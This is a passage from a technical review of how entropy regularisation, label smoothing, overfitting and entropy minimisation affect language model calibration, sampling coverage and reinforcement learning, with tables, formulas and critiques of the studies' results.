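Wang and colleagues describe this as reducing redundant supervision on predictable tokens, but their equations change only the model's inputs and leave the tokens it has to predict unchanged.

The main experiments mixed 20 million tokens of mathematics or code with a large amount of general text. The smallest model was trained on those 20 million tokens about 90 times, and the larger ones about 30 times. The table gives average benchmark accuracy in per cent.

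| Method | Mathematics, 0.6 billion parameters | Mathematics, 1.7 billion | Mathematics, 8 billion | Code, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.5 | 54.1 | 50.6 | 29.0 |
| Weight decay | 44.7 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 30.7 |
| Ordinary dropout | 45.0 | 54.1 | 51.4 | 30.7 |
| Uniform token dropout | 44.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 32.9 |
| Entropy-guided token dropout | 45.5 | 55.0 | 51.8 | 33.0 |

The entropy-guided version scored highest in every column, but it beat the next-best method by at most about half a percentage point. On code it practically tied with uniform token dropout, so selecting tokens by entropy added almost nothing there. For each method, Wang and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores.

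Changing the maximum masking rate separated held-out loss from accuracy.

| Maximum masking rate | Pass with the lowest held-out loss | Lowest held-out loss (nats) | Mathematics accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.704 | 44.3 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.692 | 44.9 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.689 | 44.9 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 0.680 | 43.8 |
| 0.4 | After 125 | 0.670 | 42.7 |

Stronger masking kept lowering the loss and delaying overfitting, but accuracy fell below the baseline at the two highest rates. In the translation experiments, by contrast, entropy regularisation often improved the task score while making the reference text less probable.

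### Penalties applied equally at every position

Wang and colleagues' token-level losses suggest that a uniform penalty would affect many tokens on which the model is rightly confident. The most predictable half of the held-out tokens had a loss near zero. In a fully fitted model, label smoothing of 0.1 would add about 0.105 nats at each of those positions, or 0.05 nats averaged over the whole text. To lower the held-out loss, it would have to reduce the loss on the other tokens by enough to outweigh this increase. For comparison, masking improved the loss of Xu and colleagues' largest model by 0.03 nats.

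The entropy threshold that Pereyra and colleagues proposed would not solve this, because after enough passes a model becomes confident about nearly all of its training text, including tokens it has only memorised. The base model was trained before the repetition, so its entropy still distinguishes predictable tokens from memorised ones. A confidence penalty could be applied only where the base model was uncertain, but Wang and colleagues did not include such a penalty in their comparisons.

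In their experiments, hiding low-entropy tokens gave an accuracy of 45.3%, compared with 44.8% for hiding either high-entropy tokens or a random selection. This doesn't show where an output penalty would work best, because hiding an input token affects the predictions that come after it and doesn't penalise confidence in the token itself.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies reports the output entropy of its trained models, and none compares its method with label smoothing or a confidence penalty. Wang and colleagues calculate entropy only to select tokens. Lovelace and colleagues call the constant E in their formula an "entropy floor", but it is an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. Xu and colleagues' token-level analysis covers only the probability of the correct token.

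The studies therefore show that regularisation reduces overfitting on repeated data, but they do not show that it does so by raising entropy. Strong weight decay could flatten overconfident predictions, improve the ranking of tokens, or both. Measuring entropy on held-out data would help separate these effects, because the gap between loss and entropy limits how much flattening alone can reduce the loss. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* calls a similar gap entropy calibration error, with entropy measured on text that the model generates.

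A direct test would be to train the same model on the same repeated text with tuned weight decay, with and without label smoothing or a confidence penalty, then fit a temperature to each version and compare held-out losses. If an entropy regulariser still lowered the loss, it would provide a benefit that weight decay and temperature scaling do not.

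## Fine-tuned large language models

Supervised fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset of prompts and responses. The argument against peaked distributions should apply most strongly here, because most prompts come with a single response and each pass raises its probability. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on models that can attempt each problem many times.

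### Pass@N falls as training continues

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They tested it on another 500. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

If a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent samples is correct is:

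1 − (1 − p)^N

Pass@N is the probability that at least one of N sampled answers is correct, averaged over the test problems. It is useful when there is a way to identify a correct answer among many wrong ones, such as unit tests for code or a proof checker for mathematics.

| Passes over the training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
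| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Further training raised the chance that a single answer was right but lowered the chance that a large set of answers contained the right one. The model's 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern, with pass@4K falling from 84.2% to 65.9%.

This can't happen on a single problem, because raising p raises pass@N for every N, but it can happen when scores are averaged over several problems. Chen and colleagues give an example with two problems. One model always answers the first problem correctly and the second incorrectly, so it scores 50% however many samples are drawn. Another model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.1, so it scores 10% with one sample but overtakes the first model with seven.

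The second model would also have a lower cross-entropy loss on these two problems. The fault therefore lies less in cross-entropy as a measure than in minimising it repeatedly on the same training examples, which is ordinary overfitting.

Measurements of confidence support this explanation. Chen and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to its complete greedy answer on each test problem. This probability rose with every epoch, and by the end only a small share of the highly confident answers were correct. The damage came mostly from easy problems. Early in the first epoch, a training step on new problems of any difficulty improved pass@256 on the test set, but near the end of that epoch, a step on the easiest problems lowered it.

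However, a high pass@4K on AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, is not evidence of mathematical skill, because guessing uniformly would score about 98%. On the 2024 problems, the model's pass@4K fell from 80.5% to 35.8%, mainly because its guesses became less varied.

### The best confidence for N samples

Chen and colleagues also derived how confident a model should be if its only goal is pass@N. Suppose it ranks its candidate answers to each problem and gives the answer at rank i a probability of q(i). Let a(i) be the share of problems on which the answer at that rank is correct. Then the expected score is:

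pass@N = 1 − Σ a(i) × (1 − q(i))^N

They prove an upper and a lower bound on the top probability, q(1), that maximises this score. For the upper bound, suppose the k highest-ranked answers include the correct one on at least a share 1 − ε of problems:

q(1) ≤ 1 − (k − 1) / (1 + (k − 1)^(N/(N−1)) × R)

R = [a(1) / (1 − a(1) − ε)]^(1/(N−1))

The lower bound depends only on the accuracy of the top two answers:

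q(1) ≥ 1 − c × S / (c + a(2) × S)

c = 1 − a(1) + a(2) and S = [a(2) / a(1)]^(1/(N−1))

The table gives both bounds at k = 2 and ε = 0.25 for a model whose first choice is right on half of the problems and whose second choice is right on a quarter.

| Samples, N | Lower bound on the best top probability | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

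As N approaches 1, both bounds approach 1, since a model with a single attempt should always give its best answer.

The bounds use the same probabilities at each rank for every problem. A model that can distinguish the problems it has solved should still have full confidence in those answers. Chen and colleagues assume only that higher-confidence answers are at least as likely to be right as lower-confidence ones, which is a weaker assumption than calibration.

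The best distribution for pass@N is usually flatter than a calibrated one. With only two candidate answers, applying a temperature of N − 1 to the true probabilities maximises the formula above. The result is calibrated at N = 2 and flatter for every larger N. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the best distribution for 256 samples gives the likelier answer a probability of about 0.50. But a calibrated model would score almost as well, because an answer with a probability of 0.1 is nearly certain to appear at least once in 256 samples. Coverage suffers in practice when the correct answer's probability drops well below 1/N.

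### Direct Coverage Optimization

This suggests a training loss that stops rewarding confidence once the correct answer is likely to appear among N samples. Direct Coverage Optimization, or DCO, replaces the negative log-probability of the correct answer y with the negative logarithm of its pass@N:

loss = −log(1 − (1 − q(y))^N)

Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by:

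F = N × (1 − q(y))^(N−1) × q(y) / (1 − (1 − q(y))^N)

At N = 1 this factor is always 1. At N = 256 it falls as the answer's probability rises, from 0.88 at a probability of 0.001 to 0.58 at 1/256, 0.21 at 0.01 and 0.003 at 0.03. Training on an example therefore almost stops once its answer has a probability of a few per cent.

Unlike a confidence penalty, DCO never pushes probability towards other answers. It also acts on the probability of the whole answer instead of each token. In the direct-answer experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced any example whose factor was below 0.3 with a new one, so training also shifted towards harder problems.

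Models trained with DCO were much less confident in their greedy answers. For each number of samples at test time, the best model was one trained for a similar number of samples, N. Models trained for large N did poorly with few samples, and the model trained with ordinary cross-entropy did poorly with many.

When a model writes out its reasoning, many different texts lead to the same answer, so its probability of reaching that answer can't be computed exactly. Chen and colleagues estimated it from 64 samples per training problem and discarded problems that the model already solved more than 10% of the time. Generating the samples took about ten times as much computation as the training step. The table shows the results on MATH.

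| Passes over the training data | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cross-entropy | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | DCO | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | DCO | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Cross-entropy | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | DCO | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

When the model reasoned before answering, its pass@64 fell by less than one point between the third and fifth passes of cross-entropy training. The sharp fall in the direct-answer experiment is therefore a poor guide to models that reason first. After five passes, DCO raised pass@64 by 3.4 points but lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points.

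Chen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, applying the factor to each proof step separately. With about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the models trained with four DCO settings proved between 55.8% and 56.5% of 2,000 test theorems, compared with 55.6% for the cross-entropy model. Differences this small could be due to chance. Pooling attempts from the cross-entropy model and all four DCO models raised the rate to 62.2%, while the cross-entropy model alone reached 57.0% with the same total number of attempts. Some of that gain may come from using five separately trained models. A comparison with a pool of five cross-entropy models would have tested this.

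### Why an entropy bonus lifts implausible tokens

A simpler way to preserve variety is to add the confidence penalty to the fine-tuning loss. Researchers often call it an entropy bonus in this setting. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that this makes nonsensical tokens more likely. A model they trained this way produced a passage about Atlantis interrupted by fragments of code and foreign words.

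As with any confidence penalty, a fully fitted model gives every unseen token the same probability, whether it is a sensible alternative or a stray code fragment. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If there is one observed continuation and the penalty weight is 0.1, the best of the three that Li and colleagues tried, the observed token would have a probability of 0.77, leaving 0.23 for the rest of the vocabulary.

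Li and colleagues point out that the gradient of the entropy bonus with respect to a token's probability grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. This overstates how fast the bonus raises very improbable tokens. They rise slowly because the change in a token's logit is proportional to its probability.

### GEM

Li and colleagues propose an alternative called GEM, short for Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization. At each position it computes a sharpened copy s of the model's distribution q, using a temperature τ below 1:

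s(i) is proportional to q(i)^(1/τ)

loss = Σ s(i) × [log q(i) − log q(y)]

GEM treats s as fixed when differentiating the loss, so the gradient on each logit is s(i) minus the target, which is the cross-entropy gradient with s in place of q. In the toy example where "all" follows "So long and thanks for", a GEM step with τ = 0.7 raises the logit of "all" by 0.49, compared with 0.56 for cross-entropy. Both lower "the" by 0.33, but GEM lowers "your" and "that" by only 0.11 and 0.05, compared with 0.15 and 0.08 for cross-entropy. Because GEM lowers the logits of improbable tokens less, the model keeps more of what it learned about them in pre-training.

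At τ = 1, GEM is ordinary cross-entropy training. At τ = 0, it lowers only the probability of the top-ranked token, and it stops once the observed token ranks first.

Li and colleagues prove that training settles where s equals the data distribution p, which makes q proportional to p^τ. The same q minimises KL(q‖p) − γ × H(q), with τ = 1/(1 + γ). This objective also contains an entropy bonus, but it takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction from cross-entropy. Tokens with zero probability under p also have zero probability under q, and the other tokens keep their ranking.

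The distribution p^τ, once rescaled, is p at a temperature of 1/τ. GEM's gradient is exactly τ times the cross-entropy gradient of a model that divides its logits by τ. With τ = 0.7, GEM therefore trains the model at a temperature of 0.7 and then uses it at a temperature of 1, which flattens its output by a factor of about 1.4. GEM differs from raising the temperature after training only in that it applies the temperature during fine-tuning, which starts from a pre-trained model and usually ends long before the model fits its data perfectly, although Li and colleagues present the two methods as different in kind. If a context has only one observed continuation, GEM with τ = 0.7, like cross-entropy, has no finite optimum.

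To test GEM, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over about 61,000 conversations. Their implementation weights each token slightly differently, which has little effect on the gradient's direction.

| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy (nats) | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Programming problems, one sample | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| Programming problems, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
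| School mathematics, greedy decoding | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| School mathematics, majority vote of 16 | 67.3% | 69.5% |
| School mathematics, pass@16 | 88.8% | 91.1% |
| Chat, win rate against GPT-4, one response | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat, win rate against GPT-4, best of 32 | 47.3% | 50.4% |

GEM improved every score based on many samples, with no meaningful loss on scores based on a single sample. It also reduced the average drop in scores caused by fine-tuning, measured across six general benchmarks, from 1.5 points to 0.3. Weight decay of 0.1 barely changed the entropy and raised pass@100 by only one point.

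The programming and chat comparisons used a sampling temperature of 0.6 for both models. Because GEM's outputs are flatter, a temperature of about 0.86 for the cross-entropy model would be a closer match. Raising the temperature might therefore give some of the gain in coverage without any change to training. The gain in greedy decoding can't come from temperature, but it is only 1.6 points.

### Label smoothing and calibration

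Fine-tuning also tends to damage calibration, and label smoothing repairs much of this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing of 0.1, and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The table shows the results for one of the datasets, a mixture called Tulu3.

| Model | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, smoothing | ECE, no smoothing | ECE, smoothing |
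|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 34.1% | 2.0% |

Calibration improved in all nine combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy on MMLU changed by −0.8 to +1.1 points. These figures concern the probabilities of a few answer options, so they don't show whether smoothing also raised the probability of implausible tokens in free text, or whether it lowered held-out loss.

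The benefit shrank in small models with large vocabularies. Among Llama 3 models, smoothing clearly helped the 8-billion-parameter model, helped the 3-billion model less, and made little difference to the 1-billion model. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a lower limit on entropy. A model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector of D numbers by an output matrix. If no entry of the internal vector exceeds a fixed size, the length of the logit vector is at most ρ√D, where ρ combines that size with the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

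Under this constraint, the lowest entropy comes from one high logit with all the others equal. The gap between them is:

G = ρ × √(D × V / (V − 1))

Writing m for (V − 1) × e^(−G), the minimum entropy is:

H ≥ log(1 + m) + G × m / (1 + m)

The minimum entropy is very sensitive to D. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a ρ that makes G equal to 20, it is 0.006 nats. Halving D while keeping ρ fixed reduces G to 14.1 and raises the minimum entropy to 1.28 nats. Doubling the vocabulary as well raises it to 2.37 nats. Smoothing has less overconfidence to remove from a model that can't become very confident.

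But ρ isn't fixed in practice, since training can enlarge the output matrix, and the bound doesn't show that any real model comes close to it. Gemma2-2B is a serious exception. With a vocabulary of 256,000 and only 2,304 internal dimensions, it was still by far the most overconfident of the three models without smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its soft-capping, which squeezes large logits towards a fixed maximum, and they say that this lowers the limit on entropy. But a tighter limit on the logits should raise the minimum entropy, so the bound doesn't explain Gemma2-2B's overconfidence.

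### Uniform and selective entropy bonuses

In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an entropy bonus works better when it acts only on uncertain tokens. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three passes on 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One version applied the bonus to every token, and another only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks outside the mathematics training: graduate-level science (GPQA), mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and school science (ARC-C).

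| Training | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 27.7 | 47.5 | 78.8 | 51.3 |
| Bonus on every token | 28.0 | 45.9 | 77.2 | 50.4 |
| Bonus on the top 20% | 29.6 | 47.9 | 79.3 | 52.3 |

Wang and colleagues propose that low-entropy tokens often carry facts such as names and numbers, which the bonus makes less reliable. High-entropy tokens are more often words like "wait" or "alternatively", where the reasoning can branch. The results fit this explanation, though two-thirds of the selective bonus's gain comes from GPQA, whose Diamond set has only 198 questions. On six mathematics benchmarks, the uniform bonus lowered the average score from 48.5 to 48.1.

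The uniform bonus was also hard to tune. A small weight hardly changed the entropy, while weights of 0.08 or more pushed some distributions towards uniformity and destabilised training. A weight of 0.06 raised the entropy but did not improve pass@32, so the extra randomness at individual tokens did not produce useful variety in the answers.

### Learning from a flatter copy of the model

CurioSFT, Wang and colleagues' method, trains the model to stay close to a flatter version of its own output distribution. A slowly updated copy of the model acts as a teacher, with its logits divided by a temperature above 1. The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus half the squared difference between the model's and the teacher's log-probabilities.

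Wang and colleagues prove that a temperature is the least disruptive way to raise entropy. Among all distributions t whose entropy exceeds that of q by at least a given amount, they look for the one with the smallest KL(t‖q). Setting the derivative of the constrained problem to zero gives:

(1 + λ) × log t(i) = log q(i) + constant

Here λ is the multiplier on the entropy constraint. The solution is q at a temperature of 1 + λ, so the teacher, unlike a uniform target, keeps the model's ranking of tokens.

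The method raises entropy more where the teacher is already uncertain. For a token with entropy H, the target increase in nats is:

increase = 0.5 × sigmoid(2 × (H − 1.2))

The increase in entropy is 0.04 nats for a token with almost no entropy, 0.25 nats for a token with 1.2 nats of entropy and 0.47 nats for one with 2.5 nats. A search then finds the temperature that produces this increase, within a permitted range of 1.1 to 1.5.

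Wang and colleagues compared CurioSFT with several alternatives, including DFT, which reweights each token's update using the model's own probabilities, and PSFT, which limits how far training can move the model. They then trained the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

| Fine-tuning method | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics | Other subjects | Mathematics after reinforcement learning |
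|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 48.5 | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| DFT | 0.29 | 48.4 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| PSFT | 0.32 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 56.8 |
| GEM | 0.66 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 56.2 |
| CurioSFT | 0.43 | 51.0 | 54.2 | 58.7 |

CurioSFT scored highest on all three averages, but entropy alone doesn't explain the order. GEM had the highest entropy but came third on mathematics after reinforcement learning. PSFT did slightly better than GEM with half the entropy. Replacing CurioSFT's adaptive temperatures with a fixed 1.3 raised the entropy to 0.45 and lowered accuracy outside mathematics by two points. Where entropy is added therefore seems to matter as much as how much is added.

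The base model had an entropy of only 0.15 nats before fine-tuning, about half that of the model trained with cross-entropy. Low entropy can therefore exist before fine-tuning as well as result from it. After reinforcement learning, CurioSFT's advantage was 5.0 points in the main experiment but only 2.3 with Qwen3-4B and 2.0 with Llama-3.1-8B.

### Entropy before reinforcement learning

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) examined whether longer fine-tuning makes later reinforcement learning less effective. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved the model at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 passes over the data. They then trained each saved model with the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

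The table gives averages over the seeds. The peak is the best score from checks run every 50 steps, with 20 samples per problem. The last two columns come from a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem.

| Passes | Entropy before (nats) | Pass@1 before | Peak pass@10 during reinforcement learning | Pass@10 before | Pass@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
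| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

Longer fine-tuning lowered entropy and raised pass@1, but the model with the highest pass@1 had the worst peak. Developers commonly pick the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, which in this case would have been the worst starting point.

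All these scores come from the same small set of 40 problems, so one problem is worth 2.5 points. The gap between the models with the shortest and longest fine-tuning is 32.5 points at the peak but only 4.4 in the evaluation with more samples. Reinforcement learning made every model worse in that evaluation, though the model fine-tuned longest still lost the most, 14.8 points. The entropy figures are even more limited, because Aphale and Liu measured entropy only for the first token after each prompt.

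The experiment also cannot separate the effect of entropy from the other effects of longer training. Across the 15 runs, the peak score had a rank correlation of +0.69 with entropy and a slightly stronger one, −0.75, with pass@1. The model trained for 3.8 passes had more entropy than those trained for 1.9 and 2.9 passes, but a lower peak score than either.

The proposed mechanism concerns the training signal. The algorithm samples eight answers to each problem and rewards an answer relative to the other seven. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the group teaches the model nothing. When each answer is right with probability p, the expected variance of the rewards, with a correct answer counted as 1, is:

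variance = p × (1 − p) × 7/8

More than half of all groups provide no training signal once p, the probability of a correct answer, falls below 0.083. In one run, the longest-trained model's pass@1 had dropped to 2% after 200 steps. At that level, about 85% of groups would contain only wrong answers.

This formula contains the success rate but not the entropy, and low entropy doesn't by itself make answers wrong. Entropy matters here mainly because a model whose answers vary little tends to solve a given problem either nearly always or almost never. If it always solved 20% of the problems and never solved the rest, its average success rate would be well above the threshold, yet no group would contain both right and wrong answers.

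A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, shows that falling entropy need not be harmful. Its entropy dropped from 0.399 to 0.185 nats between 1.0 and 5.8 passes, but its peak pass@10 rose from 86.1% to 88.8%. Its pass@1 before reinforcement learning was at least 35%, far above the threshold. Aphale and Liu therefore don't present their entropy cut-offs as universal. In their experiments, neither label smoothing nor a KL penalty during reinforcement learning rescued the longest-trained Qwen model.

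### An entropy bonus against stylistic collapse

Fine-tuned chat models also have recognisable stylistic habits. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared how often 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appeared in the output of 13 models and in human text. Headings were on average about 170 times as common in the models' output, while semicolons appeared at 3% of the rate in human text.

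Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning doesn't cause this, because four pairs of base and tuned models showed no statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence because the features vary so much. In one pair, the average ratio to human frequency rose from 8 to 105, and the difference still wasn't significant.

Mahapatra tested an entropy bonus by training four versions of Pythia-410M, a small language model, from scratch rather than by fine-tuning, with a different weight on the bonus in each. A ratio of 1 means that the features are on average as common as in human text. The last column gives the share of four-word sequences in the output that are distinct.

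| Weight of the bonus | Average ratio to human frequency | Perplexity | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.282 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.406 |
| 1.0 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.696 |
| 5.0 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.803 |

Mahapatra favours the weight of 5.0, which reduced the distance from a ratio of 1 by 40% and produced the most varied text. But the weight of 0.1 came much closer to human frequencies and added only 0.1 nats to the loss, compared with 2.8 for 5.0. Variety is also a poor reason to prefer 5.0, because random words would be even more varied. An average ratio near 1 can also mislead, since overuse of some features can cancel out underuse of others.

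## Cases where lower entropy improves results

Some training methods make a language model's output distributions much more peaked and still improve its output. One deliberately overfits the model, another rewards the model for its own confidence without checking its answers, and a third adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises high entropy, whereas the confidence penalty penalises low entropy. These results conflict with the claim that overconfidence hurts generalisation, unless the gains come from something other than low entropy or the evaluation scores don't measure the harm.

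### Hyperfitting

Under greedy decoding, pre-trained models often repeat the same sentence indefinitely. Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* that severe overfitting largely prevents this. They fine-tuned several models for 20 passes over 2,000 extracts of fiction, each 256 tokens long, until the training loss was close to zero. They used a very small learning rate and no weight decay.

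They then gave each model the first 32 tokens of 300 passages from Wikipedia, news articles and fiction, and had it generate the next 224. Three raters compared each continuation with the original text. The table gives the percentage of ratings in which the rater preferred the model's text or called the two equally good.

| Model | Original, greedy | Original, sampled | Hyperfitted, greedy | Hyperfitted, citations blocked |
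|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 4.9 | 21.1 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 17.1 | 35.6 | 45.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 25.6 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 34.4 | Not tested | 52.4 | Not tested |

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, hyperfitting added 17.3 points to the greedy score. But sampling from the original model at a temperature of 0.7, with the least probable tokens excluded, gave 12.9 of those points without any training. When raters saw only the first 96 generated tokens, the hyperfitted model scored 50.1% and the original model with sampling scored 50.5%. Much of the gain for this model therefore came from avoiding loops, which sampling also does. TinyLlama gained more, scoring 13 points higher than its own sampled text.

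Hyperfitting made predictions of real text far worse. On the 300 original passages, the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 13.1 to 103, while its entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.46. Carlsson and colleagues do not state the unit of entropy, but it is almost certainly bits, because a perplexity of 13.1 is a loss of 3.71 bits, and a pre-trained model's loss should be close to its entropy. In nats, the loss rose from 2.57 to 4.63 and the entropy fell from 2.41 to 1.01. The gap between them grew from 0.17 to 3.62 nats, so the hyperfitted model was extremely overconfident.

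In a news passage about Manchester City, the hyperfitted model gave "United" a 92.8% probability and "City" only 2% as the word after "Manchester". Neither "Manchester" nor "United" appears in the fiction it trained on, so its high confidence extended well beyond the text it had memorised.

### Tests for memorisation

A hyperfitted model could write well by reproducing its training extracts. To test this, Carlsson and colleagues added a citation blocker to the decoder. Whenever the last five tokens matched a sequence in the training data, the blocker let the model finish the current word and then ruled out the next token of the memorised passage. The ratings barely changed. Even without the blocker, fewer than 2% of generated texts shared a run of more than ten tokens with the training data, although the longest match was 40 tokens.

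Llama models trained on the same extracts in different orders disagreed on the most probable token at about 30% of positions, even when the only change was to swap two extracts. Many of the models' confident choices therefore depended on the arbitrary order of the training data. The choice of training text also affected scores. Averaged over the passages, a model hyperfitted on news scored 66.3%, compared with 40.7% for one hyperfitted on fiction, and the news model did best even on fiction passages.

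The ratings measure how good the prose seems, not whether it is accurate. In one published example, the hyperfitted Llama model explained the US Constitution's Twelfth Amendment as a correction to the "three-fifths rule", while the original model correctly linked it to the disputed election of 1800. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, hyperfitting lowered Llama's accuracy from 65.4% to 58.9% when the prompt contained no worked examples. DeepSeek lost only about one point on average.

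### A change in ranking

Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so lower entropy by itself cannot improve greedy text. Carlsson and colleagues make this point and suggest that training to a very low loss teaches a model to rank acceptable tokens first, which they call top-rank encouragement.

In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined the change in ranking directly. They hyperfitted TinyLlama, then lowered the original model's temperature in each context until its entropy matched the hyperfitted model's, which required a temperature of about 0.59. The table gives averages over 30 generated texts of 256 tokens.

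| Model | Entropy (nats) | Distinct tokens, as a share of all tokens | Repeated two-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.08 | 0.40 | 59% |
| Original at the lower temperature | 0.88 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Hyperfitted | 0.86 | 0.68 | 14% |

As expected, the lower temperature changed almost nothing. The changes in ranking are more informative. The hyperfitted model's top-ranked token differed from the original's at 43% of positions. In a separate sample of 256 generation steps, 26% of the tokens it generated had ranked second to tenth in the original model, and 13% had ranked below tenth.

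Li and colleagues then tested whether hyperfitting makes certain tokens more likely in every context. They found the 500 tokens that hyperfitting had promoted most, calculated the average change in their logits and added a fraction of it to the original model's logits. Adding even 1% of the change slightly increased repetition, and adding 50% produced severe loops. The promotions must therefore depend on context.

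The largest internal change occurred in the last transformer layer, where the model's internal vectors began to vary along many more directions. Li and colleagues suggest that this makes rare tokens easier to separate. They also trained small added matrices in only the last five layers of TinyLlama, which cut the repetition rate from 59% to 35%, compared with 14% for full hyperfitting. Changing the last layers is therefore enough to produce part of the effect, but this result doesn't establish that the extra directions cause it.

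Hyperfitting is also less reliable than the first study suggests. Full hyperfitting of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reduced its repetition rate only from 66% to 65%, although the small added matrices reduced it to between 21% and 25%.

Hyperfitting's improvement in greedy text does not depend on low entropy, since raising the temperature would undo the sharpening without changing the greedy text. Hyperfitting is therefore poor evidence that peaked distributions are useful, though it is good evidence that a network can learn better rankings while its held-out loss gets much worse.

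### Rewarding a model for its confidence

Label-free entropy minimisation makes low entropy the training goal. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three versions in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. EM-FT samples responses from the model and fine-tunes it to lower the token-level entropy along them. EM-RL uses reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. EM-INF adjusts the logits during generation without changing the model's weights.

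With a response of T tokens, one form of the EM-RL reward is:

reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T

A method called RENT uses the same reward. In its experiments, lower entropy near the end of a response, especially in the final answer, correlated most strongly with accuracy, while the entropy of early tokens showed little correlation.

Agarwal and colleagues found that EM-RL matched or outperformed two standard reinforcement-learning methods trained on 60,000 labelled examples when applied to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With EM-INF, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or outperformed GPT-4o and other leading 2024 models on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

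A related method measures entropy over meanings, so a model that reaches one answer in many wordings counts as certain. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that lowering this entropy raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6% without labels.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from about ten training steps on a single unlabelled problem. To ensure the model had not already seen the test questions, the experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model pre-trained from scratch on text that excluded them. Ten steps on one problem cannot teach a model much mathematics, so most of the gains must come from better use of abilities it already had.

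### How confidence reinforces itself

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and their limits. Their main case rewards a response if it gives the same answer as the majority of the model's other samples. A KL penalty of strength β keeps the model close to where it started. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, the best model for this combined objective gives it a probability of:

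p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

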